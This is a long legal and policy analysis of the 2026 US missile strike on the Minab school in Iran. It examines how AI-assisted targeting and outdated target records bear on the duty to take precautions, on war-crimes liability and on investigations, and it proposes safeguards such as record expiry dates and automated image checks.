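If a command uses the time that software saves to attack more targets, its staff have less time to check each record. The law requires only feasible checks, and feasibility depends partly on the time available. A force could therefore seem to lower its own legal duty by speeding up. Lawyers and other critics have four main answers to this problem, which overlap, and some writers hold more than one.

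### Who chose the tempo?

Human Rights Watch gives the strictest answer in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), arguing that an attacker's "deliberate compression" of the time for checking targets cannot excuse missed precautions. Rona, a law professor who once worked for the ICRC, reasons similarly in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), calling the attack on thousands of targets at the start of the Iran war a "strategic choice" that put heavy pressure on the people who had to judge those targets.

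This argument is strongest for fixed sites that planners chose in advance. A July letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists of targets" that included the Minab school. If the letter is right, staff had selected the building in advance rather than coming across it in the middle of a battle.

Speed may also change the standard by which people judge commanders. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that if rapid approval becomes normal, it may start to look reasonable. They defend "friction", meaning the delays that give staff time to doubt and verify. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours, or nearly one a minute, but Natali Gbele, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), puts the figure at nearly 2,000 in the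 first four days.

Every attacker chooses its tempo to some extent, so if self-imposed time limits never counted, no surprise attack could justify a shorter check. But the usual definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. It is more defensible to apply the argument to the earlier decision, and to ask whether commanders could have left enough time for checks when they set the date and the number of targets.

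### What is a surprise attack worth?

Some lawyers who advise on large-scale combat give more weight to military needs. Modirzadeh (2025) describes their school of thought without endorsing it. They accept the law but read it narrowly, favour speed and institutional discretion, and resist limits they consider "operationally unsustainable". They are thinking of wars that could threaten a country's survival and would kill very large numbers of civilians.

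Surprise is probably their best example. If an opening attack hits airfields, launchers and command posts within an hour, the enemy has little chance to disperse or fire back. Spreading the same strikes over eight days to allow more checking could lead to the deaths of the attacker's soldiers and of civilians in the cities the enemy then bombards. A commander may reasonably take that risk into account.

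Some writers also distrust judgements made after the event. Nasu distinguishes how commanders apply the law during operations, mainly through training and supervision, from how outside reviewers apply it later. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. Kumar describes Brian Cox, a retired US military lawyer, as generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful.

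These are good reasons for caution in judging a commander, but they are weaker excuses for failing to check a record. Surprise may require an attacker to hit many targets at once, but staff can usually look at satellite images beforehand without alerting the enemy. If they run out of time, dropping one doubtful warehouse from a list of 1,000 will hardly weaken the attack. The check should therefore be weighed against the military value of hitting that particular building in the first hour, which may be high for a command bunker but is probably low for most warehouses.

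### Do better tools raise the standard?

A third group argues that the rule stays the same but better technology makes more checks feasible. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), by an independent legal researcher, argues that AI leaves the rules on attacks unchanged but affects what decision-makers can foresee, compare and justify in advance. For example, an attacker whose software can reveal a new playground has less reason to call it unforeseeable.

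Gbele relies partly on the report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which calls for the use of available technical means. She also cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who argues that journalists identified the Minab school from open sources, so military staff could presumably have done the same. The journalists' work is good evidence that staff could have checked one building, but weaker evidence that they could have checked thousands, because the journalists already knew which building to look at.

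Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, writes in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt staff to obtain newer images. She argues that if the system used at Minab ran on outdated data, failing to set up these functions properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. On this argument, part of the breach would have been committed months before the strike by whoever configured the software.

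The standard can presumably also fall. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, considers wars in which an enemy disables satellites, navigation and communications. A commander who has lost satellite images can't be expected to consult them.

Feasibility has always depended on what the attacker can do, so a poor army might lawfully attack on evidence that would be inadequate for a rich one. One objection is that this penalizes forces for buying good equipment, but those forces also gain a great deal from it. If a force uses software to plan 1,000 strikes, it would be odd to ignore that software when deciding how many records its staff could check.

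### Would specific rules work better?

Terms such as "feasible" and "reasonable" are so open to dispute that some writers want firmer rules. Rona, who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, recalls that the drafters did not make failure to take precautions a war crime because they thought the standards were too vague to justify criminal punishment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that legal and policy frameworks have not kept up with AI decision-support systems.

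Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Jimena Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, goes much further and opposes relying on AI at all to help identify, select and attack targets, because she considers its risks and failings permanent.

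AI might also make existing law more specific without a new treaty. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military use of AI is making targeting law more mechanical and objective. For example, once software requires a maximum age for images, somebody has to choose a number. That number would at least be open to debate, though a programmer or contractor might end up choosing it.

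Hudson's rule applies only after civilians have died, so it would do more to prevent a second disaster than a first. An age limit on records would apply earlier, but a written limit alone is not enough. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst who told a Sky documentary that internal rules already required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that analysts repeatedly warned their superiors about overdue records, and that leaders considered the existing maintenance acceptable. If his account is accurate, the US military had a fairly specific rule and did not follow it.

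### Does a system's output count as verification?

Woodcock and Dorsey distinguish verification from the output of machine-learning models, which make statistical inferences and always have some error rate. The distinction is useful for language models, which can produce false statements that sound confident, but it is too sharp as a general test, because a human analyst who looks at a roof and concludes that sailors work underneath also makes an inference.

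A more useful test is whether the output adds current evidence about how the building is used. A language model that summarises a nine-year-old record has verified nothing, even if the summary is new. Just Security warns that software of this kind may give an old classification a "false aura of analytical confidence". If a program compares last week's image with the one behind the original classification, it does add current evidence, though a person still has to decide what that evidence means.

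In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC says that the people who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. It accepts that well-designed tools may help reduce civilian harm. On this view, a commander can rely on software much as on intelligence reports, but remains responsible for the decision.

Gbele argues that the duty to verify extends to the reliability of the software, because having a person approve the strike is not enough if an opaque or poorly tested system has filtered everything that person sees. Human Rights Watch takes a stricter view, arguing that a force can't comply with the law if it uses a system whose behaviour it doesn't sufficiently understand. It adds that formal methods and simulations can assess such systems only partially.

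None of these writers gives a required accuracy rate, and a single figure would not make much sense. A tool that misses one converted building in ten may be very useful for choosing which records a person should read first, but that accuracy would be a poor reason to skip human review of a building beside a housing estate. The commander also needs the tool's error rate for recognising schools rather than its rate for spotting tanks.

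An average can also hide uneven performance. A program that learned what schools look like mostly from large city schools with sports fields might do well in a general test and still miss a village school in a converted barracks. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that unaddressed bias may affect compliance with the law, especially the duty to take precautions.

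### What does a re-vetting warning change?

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, the Pentagon's target-development platform itself displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. If so, claiming ignorance would be harder than if the only warning had been an analyst's note in an unconnected tool.

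The legal effect of such a warning probably depends on what caused it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each site has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of becoming civilian. After nine years without a check, the chance that a record is wrong is about 4.4 per cent (1 − 0.995⁹). A warning triggered automatically by the record's age doesn't change that figure, and only makes sure the officer knows how old the evidence is.

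A warning about visible changes at the site is different because it gives the officer evidence about the building as well as the file. If the software flags 90 per cent of outdated records and 10 per cent of correct ones, a flag raises the chance that this record is wrong from 4.4 to about 29 per cent.

An age warning alone probably does not trigger the Protocol's presumption of civilian status. That presumption protects places normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and a depot is not such a place unless it has become one. Britain requires substantial doubt, and would probably not consider a 4.4 per cent risk enough. A flag that shows a playground and new gates would be a much stronger reason to apply the presumption.

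The old record may be enough to overcome the Pentagon's broader presumption. A warning that the record is old makes it weaker evidence but doesn't contradict it, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is still enough.

In practice the duty to verify comes first, so staff who have time to resolve the warning should do so. The presumption determines the outcome only if they can't check, or if they check and still don't know.

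Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that whether a commander knew or should have known that a target might be a school affects whether the attack was lawful. They think analysts' doubts about the Minab building suggest that commanders should have known of the risk. This conclusion is more convincing if the doubts appeared as an alert on the platform than if they were recorded only in another database.

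Giving warnings legal weight could tempt a command to turn them off. But Bo argues that failing to configure available warnings can itself be a breach, so turning them off might not protect the command legally.

### Must a force that finds targets with AI also check them with AI?

The treaty does not mention any particular technology, and an officer who verifies a building with a recent photograph and a phone call has met the duty without AI. Having AI therefore does not oblige a force to use it for every check.

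The case for a duty is stronger when a force uses AI to produce more targets than its staff can check by hand. In the earlier example, the team needed more than eight days to re-check every record but could examine the 139 records flagged by software in about 28 hours. Lack of time is a weak excuse for checking nothing when a force has that option.

The force could still start earlier, assign more analysts or attack fewer targets. If it rejects these options and has a suitable tool, the duty to do everything feasible seems to require using the tool. Viveros Álvarez would presumably prefer that the force attack fewer targets.

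An unsuitable checker could wrongly clear buildings as targets and make people less careful, so the military would have to test it first on sites whose current use it already knows. It is also unclear how much was feasible in February 2026. Central Command has added AI checks since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, but these may not have been ready at the time. Comparing an old image with a new one, however, required no new technology.

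### Three cases

The table applies each line of argument to three hypothetical cases. In the first, planners have two months to prepare an attack on a depot at the edge of a town, and nobody has checked the depot's record for nine years. The second case is the same, except that the record carries a re-vetting warning. In the third, a drone crew can see a mobile launcher preparing to fire.

| Argument | Unchecked depot | Depot with a warning | Launcher about to fire |
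|---|---|---|---|
| **A chosen tempo is no excuse** | Re-check it or leave it out | Same, with less excuse for failing to do so | Attack after quick checks, since the enemy set the deadline |
| **Military value counts** | Re-check it, unless time has run out and the depot is vital | Attack without a check only for a stronger military reason | Attack after quick checks |
| **Better tools raise the standard** | Compare old and new images, with software if available | Use the same tools to resolve the warning | Include an automatic no-strike check if it takes seconds |
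| **Specific rules are needed** | Apply a fixed age limit | Bar the attack until someone clears the warning | Allow an exception for urgent threats, perhaps with limits on AI identification |

The unchecked depot is worth re-checking. Suppose that a converted building would have 100 people inside and that the missile would kill them all. With a 4.4 per cent chance of conversion, the expected number of deaths from this error is 4.4 without a re-check. An analyst could remove most of that risk in four hours, and the planners have two months.

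If the warning reflects visible changes, the expected number rises to about 29. Even a lawyer who gives great weight to surprise would find it hard to defend attacking without checking the target again, unless the depot held something like missiles that the enemy was about to use. If the warning reflects only the record's age, the expected number stays at 4.4, but the officer can no longer say that no one noticed the age.

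The launcher is different because delay may kill people and the crew has current information. They should still look for civilians nearby and run a no-strike check if there is time. If the crew can't see the vehicle clearly and has only a computer's label, the main issue is again how reliable the software is. A lorry carrying pipes can look like a launcher, and the label is no more accurate when the decision is urgent.

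Most of these writers could probably accept the same result for the launcher, and for the depot when planners have two months. Even the Pentagon's examples of feasible precautions include periodic review of approved targets. Lawyers on all sides generally agree that people remain responsible for the decision when software helps prepare it.

The hard case is a depot that staff add to the target list the night before a surprise attack, along with several hundred other targets from old records. One side would argue that the commander created the rush, and the other that hitting the enemy all at once has military value. For an ordinary depot, the first argument is better, because staff can leave it off the first night's list, check it the next day and attack it then if it is still military. If the depot holds missiles that will be gone by morning, the second argument is a serious one, and the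 commander may have to accept some doubt that another day of checking would have removed.

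## Who answers for a strike that rested on an old record?

When a missile hits a school that a database still lists as a naval building, lawyers can ask whether the state broke the law of war, whether anyone committed a war crime, and whether any service member neglected a duty. Each question requires different proof, so the answer can be yes to some and no to others. Most of the disagreement about the Minab strike is over whether anyone committed a war crime.

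### The state

A 1907 Hague convention that the United States ratified makes a country at war responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. General international law extends this responsibility to all of a state's agencies, including its intelligence services. Holding a state responsible doesn't require proof of what any one person was thinking. A state breaches its duty to verify targets if it fails to take feasible precautions.

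When an error builds up over years, the people involved may each lack something that another knows. At Minab, this may have been true of the analyst who reportedly recognised the school, the DIA staff who kept the old entry and the Central Command officers who used it. The United States answers for all of them, so it can't use those gaps in knowledge as a defence.

A government that breaks the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, as Kumar notes, but victims have few ways to collect it. In one precedent involving the same two countries, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed. Iran's case relied on an aviation treaty, which would not cover a school, and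 on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended.

### What a war crime requires

A war crime is an offence by an individual, and failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. According to Kumar, a court would have to find a serious violation that had grave consequences for the victims and was committed with criminal intent. Bo identifies two crimes that might fit the strike on the school: directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that the attacker has not properly directed at a military target.

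Lawyers distinguish several states of mind. An officer who knows that a building is a school and attacks it acts intentionally. One who realises that the building may well be a school, and attacks without checking, is reckless. One who never considers the possibility, although a careful colleague would have, is negligent, and negligence alone is generally not enough for a war crime.

An error by many people is hard to prosecute because a court has to find the act and the required state of mind in the same person. The analyst who recognised the school did not plan the attack, and the officers who planned it apparently did not know about the school. A prosecutor can't combine the analyst's knowledge with the officers' actions to convict anyone.

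Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), sometimes allows prosecutors to charge a commander with failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Orenstein, who analysed the strike for Just Security in March 2026, thinks such a charge would probably fail unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the building's wrong label. The Statute is stricter on military commanders than Orenstein suggests, because they can be liable if they "should have known" of the crimes. But the charge also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and none did if they all made honest mistakes.

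### Is recklessness enough?

If a war crime requires intention, hardly any strike based on an old record will qualify. If recklessness is enough, some will.

The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state. In its 1998 Delalić judgment, it held that judges could infer intention from "the taking of an excessive risk". In Galić, it held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. W.J. Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, said that "wilful" covered intention and "a high degree of recklessness". Kumar, who collects these statements, writes that the ICRC also considers recklessness sufficient.

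The Rome Statute is narrower. It criminalises "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects, and Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, ICC judges ruled in the case of Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba that recklessness does not meet this test. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so it could normally act on the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

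US law is also narrow. In the US military, "willfully" generally means intentionally. The federal War Crimes Act covers murder and intentional serious injury, but according to Orenstein it excludes collateral damage and harm from a lawful attack. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for US forces, lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors must charge ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Even Brian Cox, the retired military lawyer who doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, has compared this approach to forcing a square peg through a round hole.

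The dispute is partly about what "intentionally" means. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) explains that lawyers from civil-law countries are more likely than common-law lawyers to read the word as including recklessness. It is also about how much authority tribunals have. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), an article from Georgetown's law school, points out that the case for recklessness relies mainly on tribunal judgments, although states have the primary responsibility for trying these offences. The judgments are also inconsistent. A digest by the Case Matrix Network notes that judges at the Rwanda tribunal accepted recklessness in place of intent in some cases and rejected it in another.

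A good reason to include recklessness is that otherwise a commander who avoids checking would be safer from prosecution than one who checks. The main reason against it is that many lawful attacks put civilians at risk, and a loose standard could turn ordinary misjudgements into crimes. Fenrick's "high degree" of recklessness seems a sensible compromise, though states have not clearly accepted it.

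It also matters whether a court looks at one building or the whole list. In the earlier example, a record unchecked for ten years has a 4.9 per cent chance of being wrong, so an officer approving that one target might honestly consider the risk low. But if a commander approves 100 such records, the chance that all of them are right is below 1 per cent (0.951¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The commander can be almost sure that at least one building is now civilian, without knowing which.

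Oona Hathaway, a former Pentagon special counsel, and Azmat Khan make the related argument that mistaken strikes often result from identifiable, predictable failures in the system. A court would probably hesitate to convict on statistics alone, since any long bombing campaign is almost certain to include mistakes. The statistics are stronger evidence of recklessness if the commander knew about the risk and could have reduced it with little effort.

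### Dereliction of duty

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the military code, a more realistic charge than a war crime. A prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. An officer whose job included comparing DIA data with recent images could be guilty of failing to do so, even if they sincerely believed the building was military.

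The charge still requires a particular person who had a specific duty. If ten people each assumed that someone else had checked the building, prosecutors may struggle to show whose job it was. The code also generally sets a five-year limit on prosecution, so a failure to correct the entry in 2019 may already be too old to prosecute, whereas a failure to recheck it in February 2026 is not.

Orenstein also notes that Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members. A civilian analyst at the DIA might be fired or reprimanded, but would not face a court-martial for dereliction. That could leave the officers at the end of the process more exposed to punishment than the civilians who maintained the data.

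### How lawyers have judged Minab

Orenstein saw a breach of the duty to take precautions but probably no war crime, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Orenstein reached this view about four months before CNN reported that senior officers had bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

Bo went further in the same month, arguing that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considered the failures at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to argue the planners had not at least consciously accepted the risk. This conclusion was too strong for what was public in March, because these staff may not have noticed an error that careful staff would have. The later reports of warnings are better evidence of awareness.

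The more than 100 experts who signed the April statement in Just Security were more cautious. They thought the strike could be a war crime if evidence emerged that those responsible had been reckless.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran made that finding in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that US forces had deliberately targeted the building and that their failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". It found that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly, and therefore saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

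"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs to convict. The mission also said it did not have US answers to its questions or the Pentagon's full findings. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply. The mission cannot bring criminal cases itself, and its report goes to the UN Human Rights Council for discussion (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

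The UN fact-finding mission's legal reasoning soon drew criticism, including from people who are not defending the war. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission should have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) is harsher, though it also calls the US and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and expresses no doubt that all three countries have committed war crimes.

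The mission's finding has at least two weak points. An indiscriminate attack is normally one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military target, but at Minab the attacker aimed precisely at a building that planners apparently believed was military. The mission's supporters could reasonably reply that an attacker who doesn't find out what is in a building has not directed the attack at a military target, but this stretches the usual meaning. The finding also depends on customary law, because the Rome Statute has no general crime of indiscriminate attack.

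The finding is also weak because the mission described "the US" as reckless. A state can breach the duty to verify, but a criminal court would need to know which person knew of the risk and decided to take it. The mission could hardly identify that person without American cooperation, so its finding is a good reason to investigate individuals but not enough to convict anyone.

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, published on 17 November 2026, the law professors Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum examined whether the strike violated the law of war. They addressed US accountability the next day in Just Security's *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Separating the two questions is useful because the evidence that the state broke the law is much stronger than the evidence against any individual.

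### Which facts would change the conclusions?

The bypassed warnings matter most, and how much they prove depends on their wording. A message that much of the Iranian target list was years old would show that commanders knew of a general risk, but not that anyone knew about the school. It would weaken Orenstein's account of an error that nobody in the chain had noticed, and strengthen the case for recklessness or dereliction. An alert attached to the Minab building, especially one that mentioned a school, would be far more serious.

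The table gives rough answers for several possible findings. The column on recklessness assumes that a court follows the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach.

| If investigators found that... | State's breach of precautions | War crime by recklessness | War crime under the Rome Statute | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning reached anyone who planned or approved the strike** | Still likely, because a check was easy | Weak case | Very weak case | Possible, if someone skipped a required check |
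| **Commanders bypassed a general warning about old data** | Very likely | Possible | Weak case | Stronger case |
| **Someone ignored a sign that this building might be a school** | Almost certain | Strong case | Weak, unless they were practically sure | Strong case |
| **Someone knew it was a school before approving the strike** | Almost certain | Strong case | Strong case | Strong case, though a minor charge |
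| **Staff had been assured that Maven caught old records** | Still likely | Weaker case against those staff | Very weak case | Weaker against staff, stronger against whoever misled them |

Orenstein also raises the possibility that officers may have had a chance to stop the next missile if they saw the result of the first before the next one was due to hit. The injured teacher's account makes this less likely, because she said the missiles hit less than a minute apart. If planners had programmed all of them in advance, the better question is why nobody checked the building before the launch.

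Kumar also asks whether decisions far above the targeting staff were reckless. Before the war, Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and ProPublica found that 90 per cent of the military's teams for reducing civilian harm were gone. Removing people who might catch errors makes such errors more foreseeable. But to hold an official criminally responsible, a prosecutor would have to show that the official understood this risk and that the missing staff would probably have caught the mistake at Minab. Kumar describes Hegseth's role as an open question.

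### What happened after Belgrade and Kunduz

The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 accepted that recklessness, but not simple negligence, could be enough for an unlawful attack. It still recommended against investigating the bombing of the Chinese embassy. It reasoned that the aircrew had received the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible when officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

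Commanders could use the same argument about Minab, since the DIA supplied the old data. The argument would be less persuasive if they had received warnings about that data. The committee cleared the people who dropped the bombs and the people at the top, but it did not consider in any depth those at the CIA who had chosen the building.

The CIA handled discipline internally, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six other people in April 2000. The United States had already agreed to compensate China, and China had agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings.

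After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the military disciplined 16 service members, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and letters of reprimand to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. Investigators had found that some personnel broke the law of armed conflict, but the military said the label "war crimes" was "typically reserved for intentional acts". It offered families about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each wounded, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

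Per victim, this was far less than China received for the embassy's dead and injured ($4.5 million in all). The difference probably reflects China's diplomatic power more than the seriousness of the mistakes. According to Kumar, the US does not admit wrongdoing when it makes such payments, or try to meet international standards for compensation.

The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. After American forces hit a mosque in Syria and killed 38 people, a UN commission found that they had not taken all feasible precautions, but the United States stopped short of finding fault. Kumar notes that American inquiries from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes. Given this record, Minab is more likely to lead to reprimands and voluntary payments than to a war crimes trial.

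### Does the software supplier share responsibility?

Victims would find it very hard to sue a company such as Palantir in an American court. Families of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the US government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992, holding that the government's protection from lawsuits over combat activities also covered the manufacturers. Contractors can also defend themselves by showing that they followed government-approved specifications and warned the government about dangers it didn't know of.

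Criminal liability is even less likely. The ICC tries people, not companies, and an employee accused of assisting a crime is generally liable only if they acted in order to make it easier to commit. Someone who wrote software for managing targets, without knowing about the school, would be far from meeting that test.

Palantir may still bear some responsibility in a broader sense, depending on what it promised. Bo explains that military planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses. If Palantir delivered a function for flagging old data and the command left it off, the command bears most of the blame. If Palantir knew that users wrongly expected Maven to detect old records and didn't correct them, its share would be larger. The contract, training material and messages between Palantir and Central Command would help establish how to divide responsibility, but none is public.

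### What must an investigation find out?

Customary law requires states to investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. Orenstein adds that Pentagon rules require an inquiry whenever there is a credible allegation that the law of war was violated.

The Pentagon is investigating Minab under Army Regulation 15-6, under which a commander appoints someone to establish what happened and recommend action. An official told NPR that the inquiry would examine how the mistake happened. Kumar doubts that such an inquiry will consider the possibility of a war crime. That is a real danger when a military counts only intentional acts as war crimes. If investigators assume from the start that the strike was a mistake, they may not ask who knew about the risk.

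In July, six UN-appointed experts wrote to the US government about the strike. Their letter, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026), lists conflicting American statements. For example, a day after Trump blamed Iran, Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, left the matter to investigators but added that "tragic mistakes occur". Such statements put pressure on investigators, because an honest finding will contradict a senior official.

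Orenstein argues that the law also requires an independent and publicly disclosed investigation. Independence is easier to defend than disclosure, because the people involved in a strike are poorly placed to investigate it. The customary rule doesn't expressly mention publication, but without it, the families and other governments can't tell whether the United States has met its obligation.

AI makes such an investigation harder if nobody can reconstruct what the software did. Bo recommends better logs of decisions and mentions audit trails that use blockchain, a way of storing records so that later changes are easy to detect. An ordinary log that users can't alter might do just as well. For a strike like Minab, investigators would need to know:

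- which version of the target record the software used, and the date and source of the evidence for the building's function;
- whether the software compared that evidence with newer images or other databases, or never ran the check;
- which warnings appeared, who saw them, and who dismissed them and why;
- why the software ranked or recommended the site, including any instructions to a language model and its exact answers;
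- who opened the file, for how long, and what they changed or approved.

These records would help investigators separate negligence from recklessness. An officer who dismissed a warning about the school is more likely to have been reckless than one whose screen displayed no warning. But even a complete log can't prove that an officer read or understood a warning, so investigators would still have to interview people and examine their training.

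The military also has to save these records at the time, because running the school's file through the current system would not reliably show investigators what the planners saw in February. A language model may answer the same question differently on another day, and Central Command and Palantir changed Maven after the strike.

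## What safeguards would faster targeting need?

Since the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and websites, and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

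The changes fit the reported causes of the strike, but the most important details are not public. They include how old a record can be before staff must refresh it, whether an officer can dismiss a flag, and how many outdated records the new checks have found. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that old intelligence could lead to deadly errors. Palantir also has a business reason to advertise improvements. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington.

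Nine safeguards could reduce the danger from old records. Some are already US rules, at least on paper, and officials or outside experts have proposed others. The rest are inferences from the strikes.

### Dates that mean something

Every record should show when someone last confirmed the building's function. US records already carry a date, but it changes whenever an analyst edits the text. A better display would have separate dates for the function, the coordinates and the text. The function date would change only after someone had examined newer evidence and attached it. An officer looking at the Minab school's entry would then have seen that the coordinates were recent but that nobody had confirmed the function for about a decade.

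Marta Bo's proposal that targeting platforms flag the age of their data would be easy to apply to new records. For old records, an analyst may be unable to tell when anyone last checked the site, and should then enter "unknown". The main risk is that a busy analyst will glance at a file and give it today's date, so analysts should attach the new evidence whenever they update a date.

An expiry date goes further by barring staff from using a target record after that date until they have re-vetted it. The US military already has age limits for these records, including the three-to-five-year rule a former DIA analyst described, but it seems not to have enforced them.

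Three to five years is also too long for ordinary buildings. NPR reported, in the article carried by OPB, that the attack on the Minab base also hit a public health clinic. Satellite images show that a wall separated the clinic from the base around 2024, and local media reported that it opened in 2025. A record checked in late 2023 would still have been within a three-year limit in February 2026, but it would not have shown the clinic.

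A rough calculation helps to choose the interval between checks. Suppose again that 0.5 per cent of sites become civilian each year, that a check takes four hours, and that checks catch every change.

| Time between checks | Hours of work a year for 1,000 records | Outdated records on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 800 | About 13 |
| One year | 4,000 | 2 or 3 |
| Three months | 16,000 | Fewer than 1 |

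Shortening the limit from five years to one removes about ten errors and takes 3,200 extra hours of work. Shortening it from one year to three months removes about two more and takes another 12,000 hours. A yearly limit for ordinary buildings, with a quick look at recent images shortly before a strike, is therefore a better use of time than a very short limit for the whole list.

Expiry dates work badly if much of a country's list expires just before a war, because a commander will be tempted to extend every deadline with one order. Staff can avoid this by spreading the dates over the year and telling the commander each month how many records have lapsed.

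### Blocks instead of warnings

Targeting software could block an expired record from the strike list until someone re-vetted it or an authorised officer overrode the block for that one target. The software would store the officer's name and reason. A block would be harder to bypass than the warnings that senior officers reportedly ignored before the Minab strike.

Medicine offers some evidence on how well this works. In a 2010 trial, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing two dangerously interacting drugs together. Doctors gave up the order in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

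In war, a similar delay could let a missile launcher escape, so the block should apply only to fixed sites. These include old buildings that staff add at short notice as dynamic targets. Officers should also have to override each record separately. At two minutes each, 1,000 overrides would take more than 33 hours, so a commander in a hurry would have a reason to drop the least important targets.

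The block is an inference from CNN's account of the bypassed warnings, but the US Senate Armed Services Committee already supports part of the logging. It wants military AI systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### New evidence about the building

Analysts usually compare old and new satellite images only on request, and military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of the Minab school. A command could instead compare images of every fixed target automatically, starting from the image that led to the original classification. It would need to buy or collect recent images and have people check the detected changes for false alarms.

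Such a comparison would probably have shown the new walls around both the school and the clinic. It would have done little to protect the Amiriyah shelter, where the key question was who was sleeping inside. It also would not have corrected the Belgrade coordinates, which were wrong from the start.

Software can also check targets against lists of schools and hospitals, and against the online maps that some targeting experts have suggested. Central Command may already use its extra open-source intelligence for this. The software would measure the distance from each target's outline to the nearest listed school or hospital and send close matches to a person.

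The distance is hard to choose. A 50-metre limit may miss a school that a map marks at the centre of its village instead of at its actual location, but a 500-metre limit could flag most of the targets in a dense city. Varying the limit according to the precision of each map or list would help.

This check had a good chance of finding the Minab school, which had what Just Security calls a "years-long online presence". Checking a phone book could have done the same for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Minab clinic is a harder case because Hossein Salami, then commander-in-chief of the Revolutionary Guard, cut the ribbon at its opening, according to the NPR report. A program reading the local news could find the clinic but might also treat Salami's visit as a sign that the building was military, so a person would have to read the article.

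Staff should also confirm a building's function from a source that does not copy the same database. Human Rights Watch says US forces have improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. But having several sources is not enough, as the circular check in Belgrade showed. The software would have to trace each piece of intelligence to its origin, count copies as one source, and require at least one recent piece with a separate origin.

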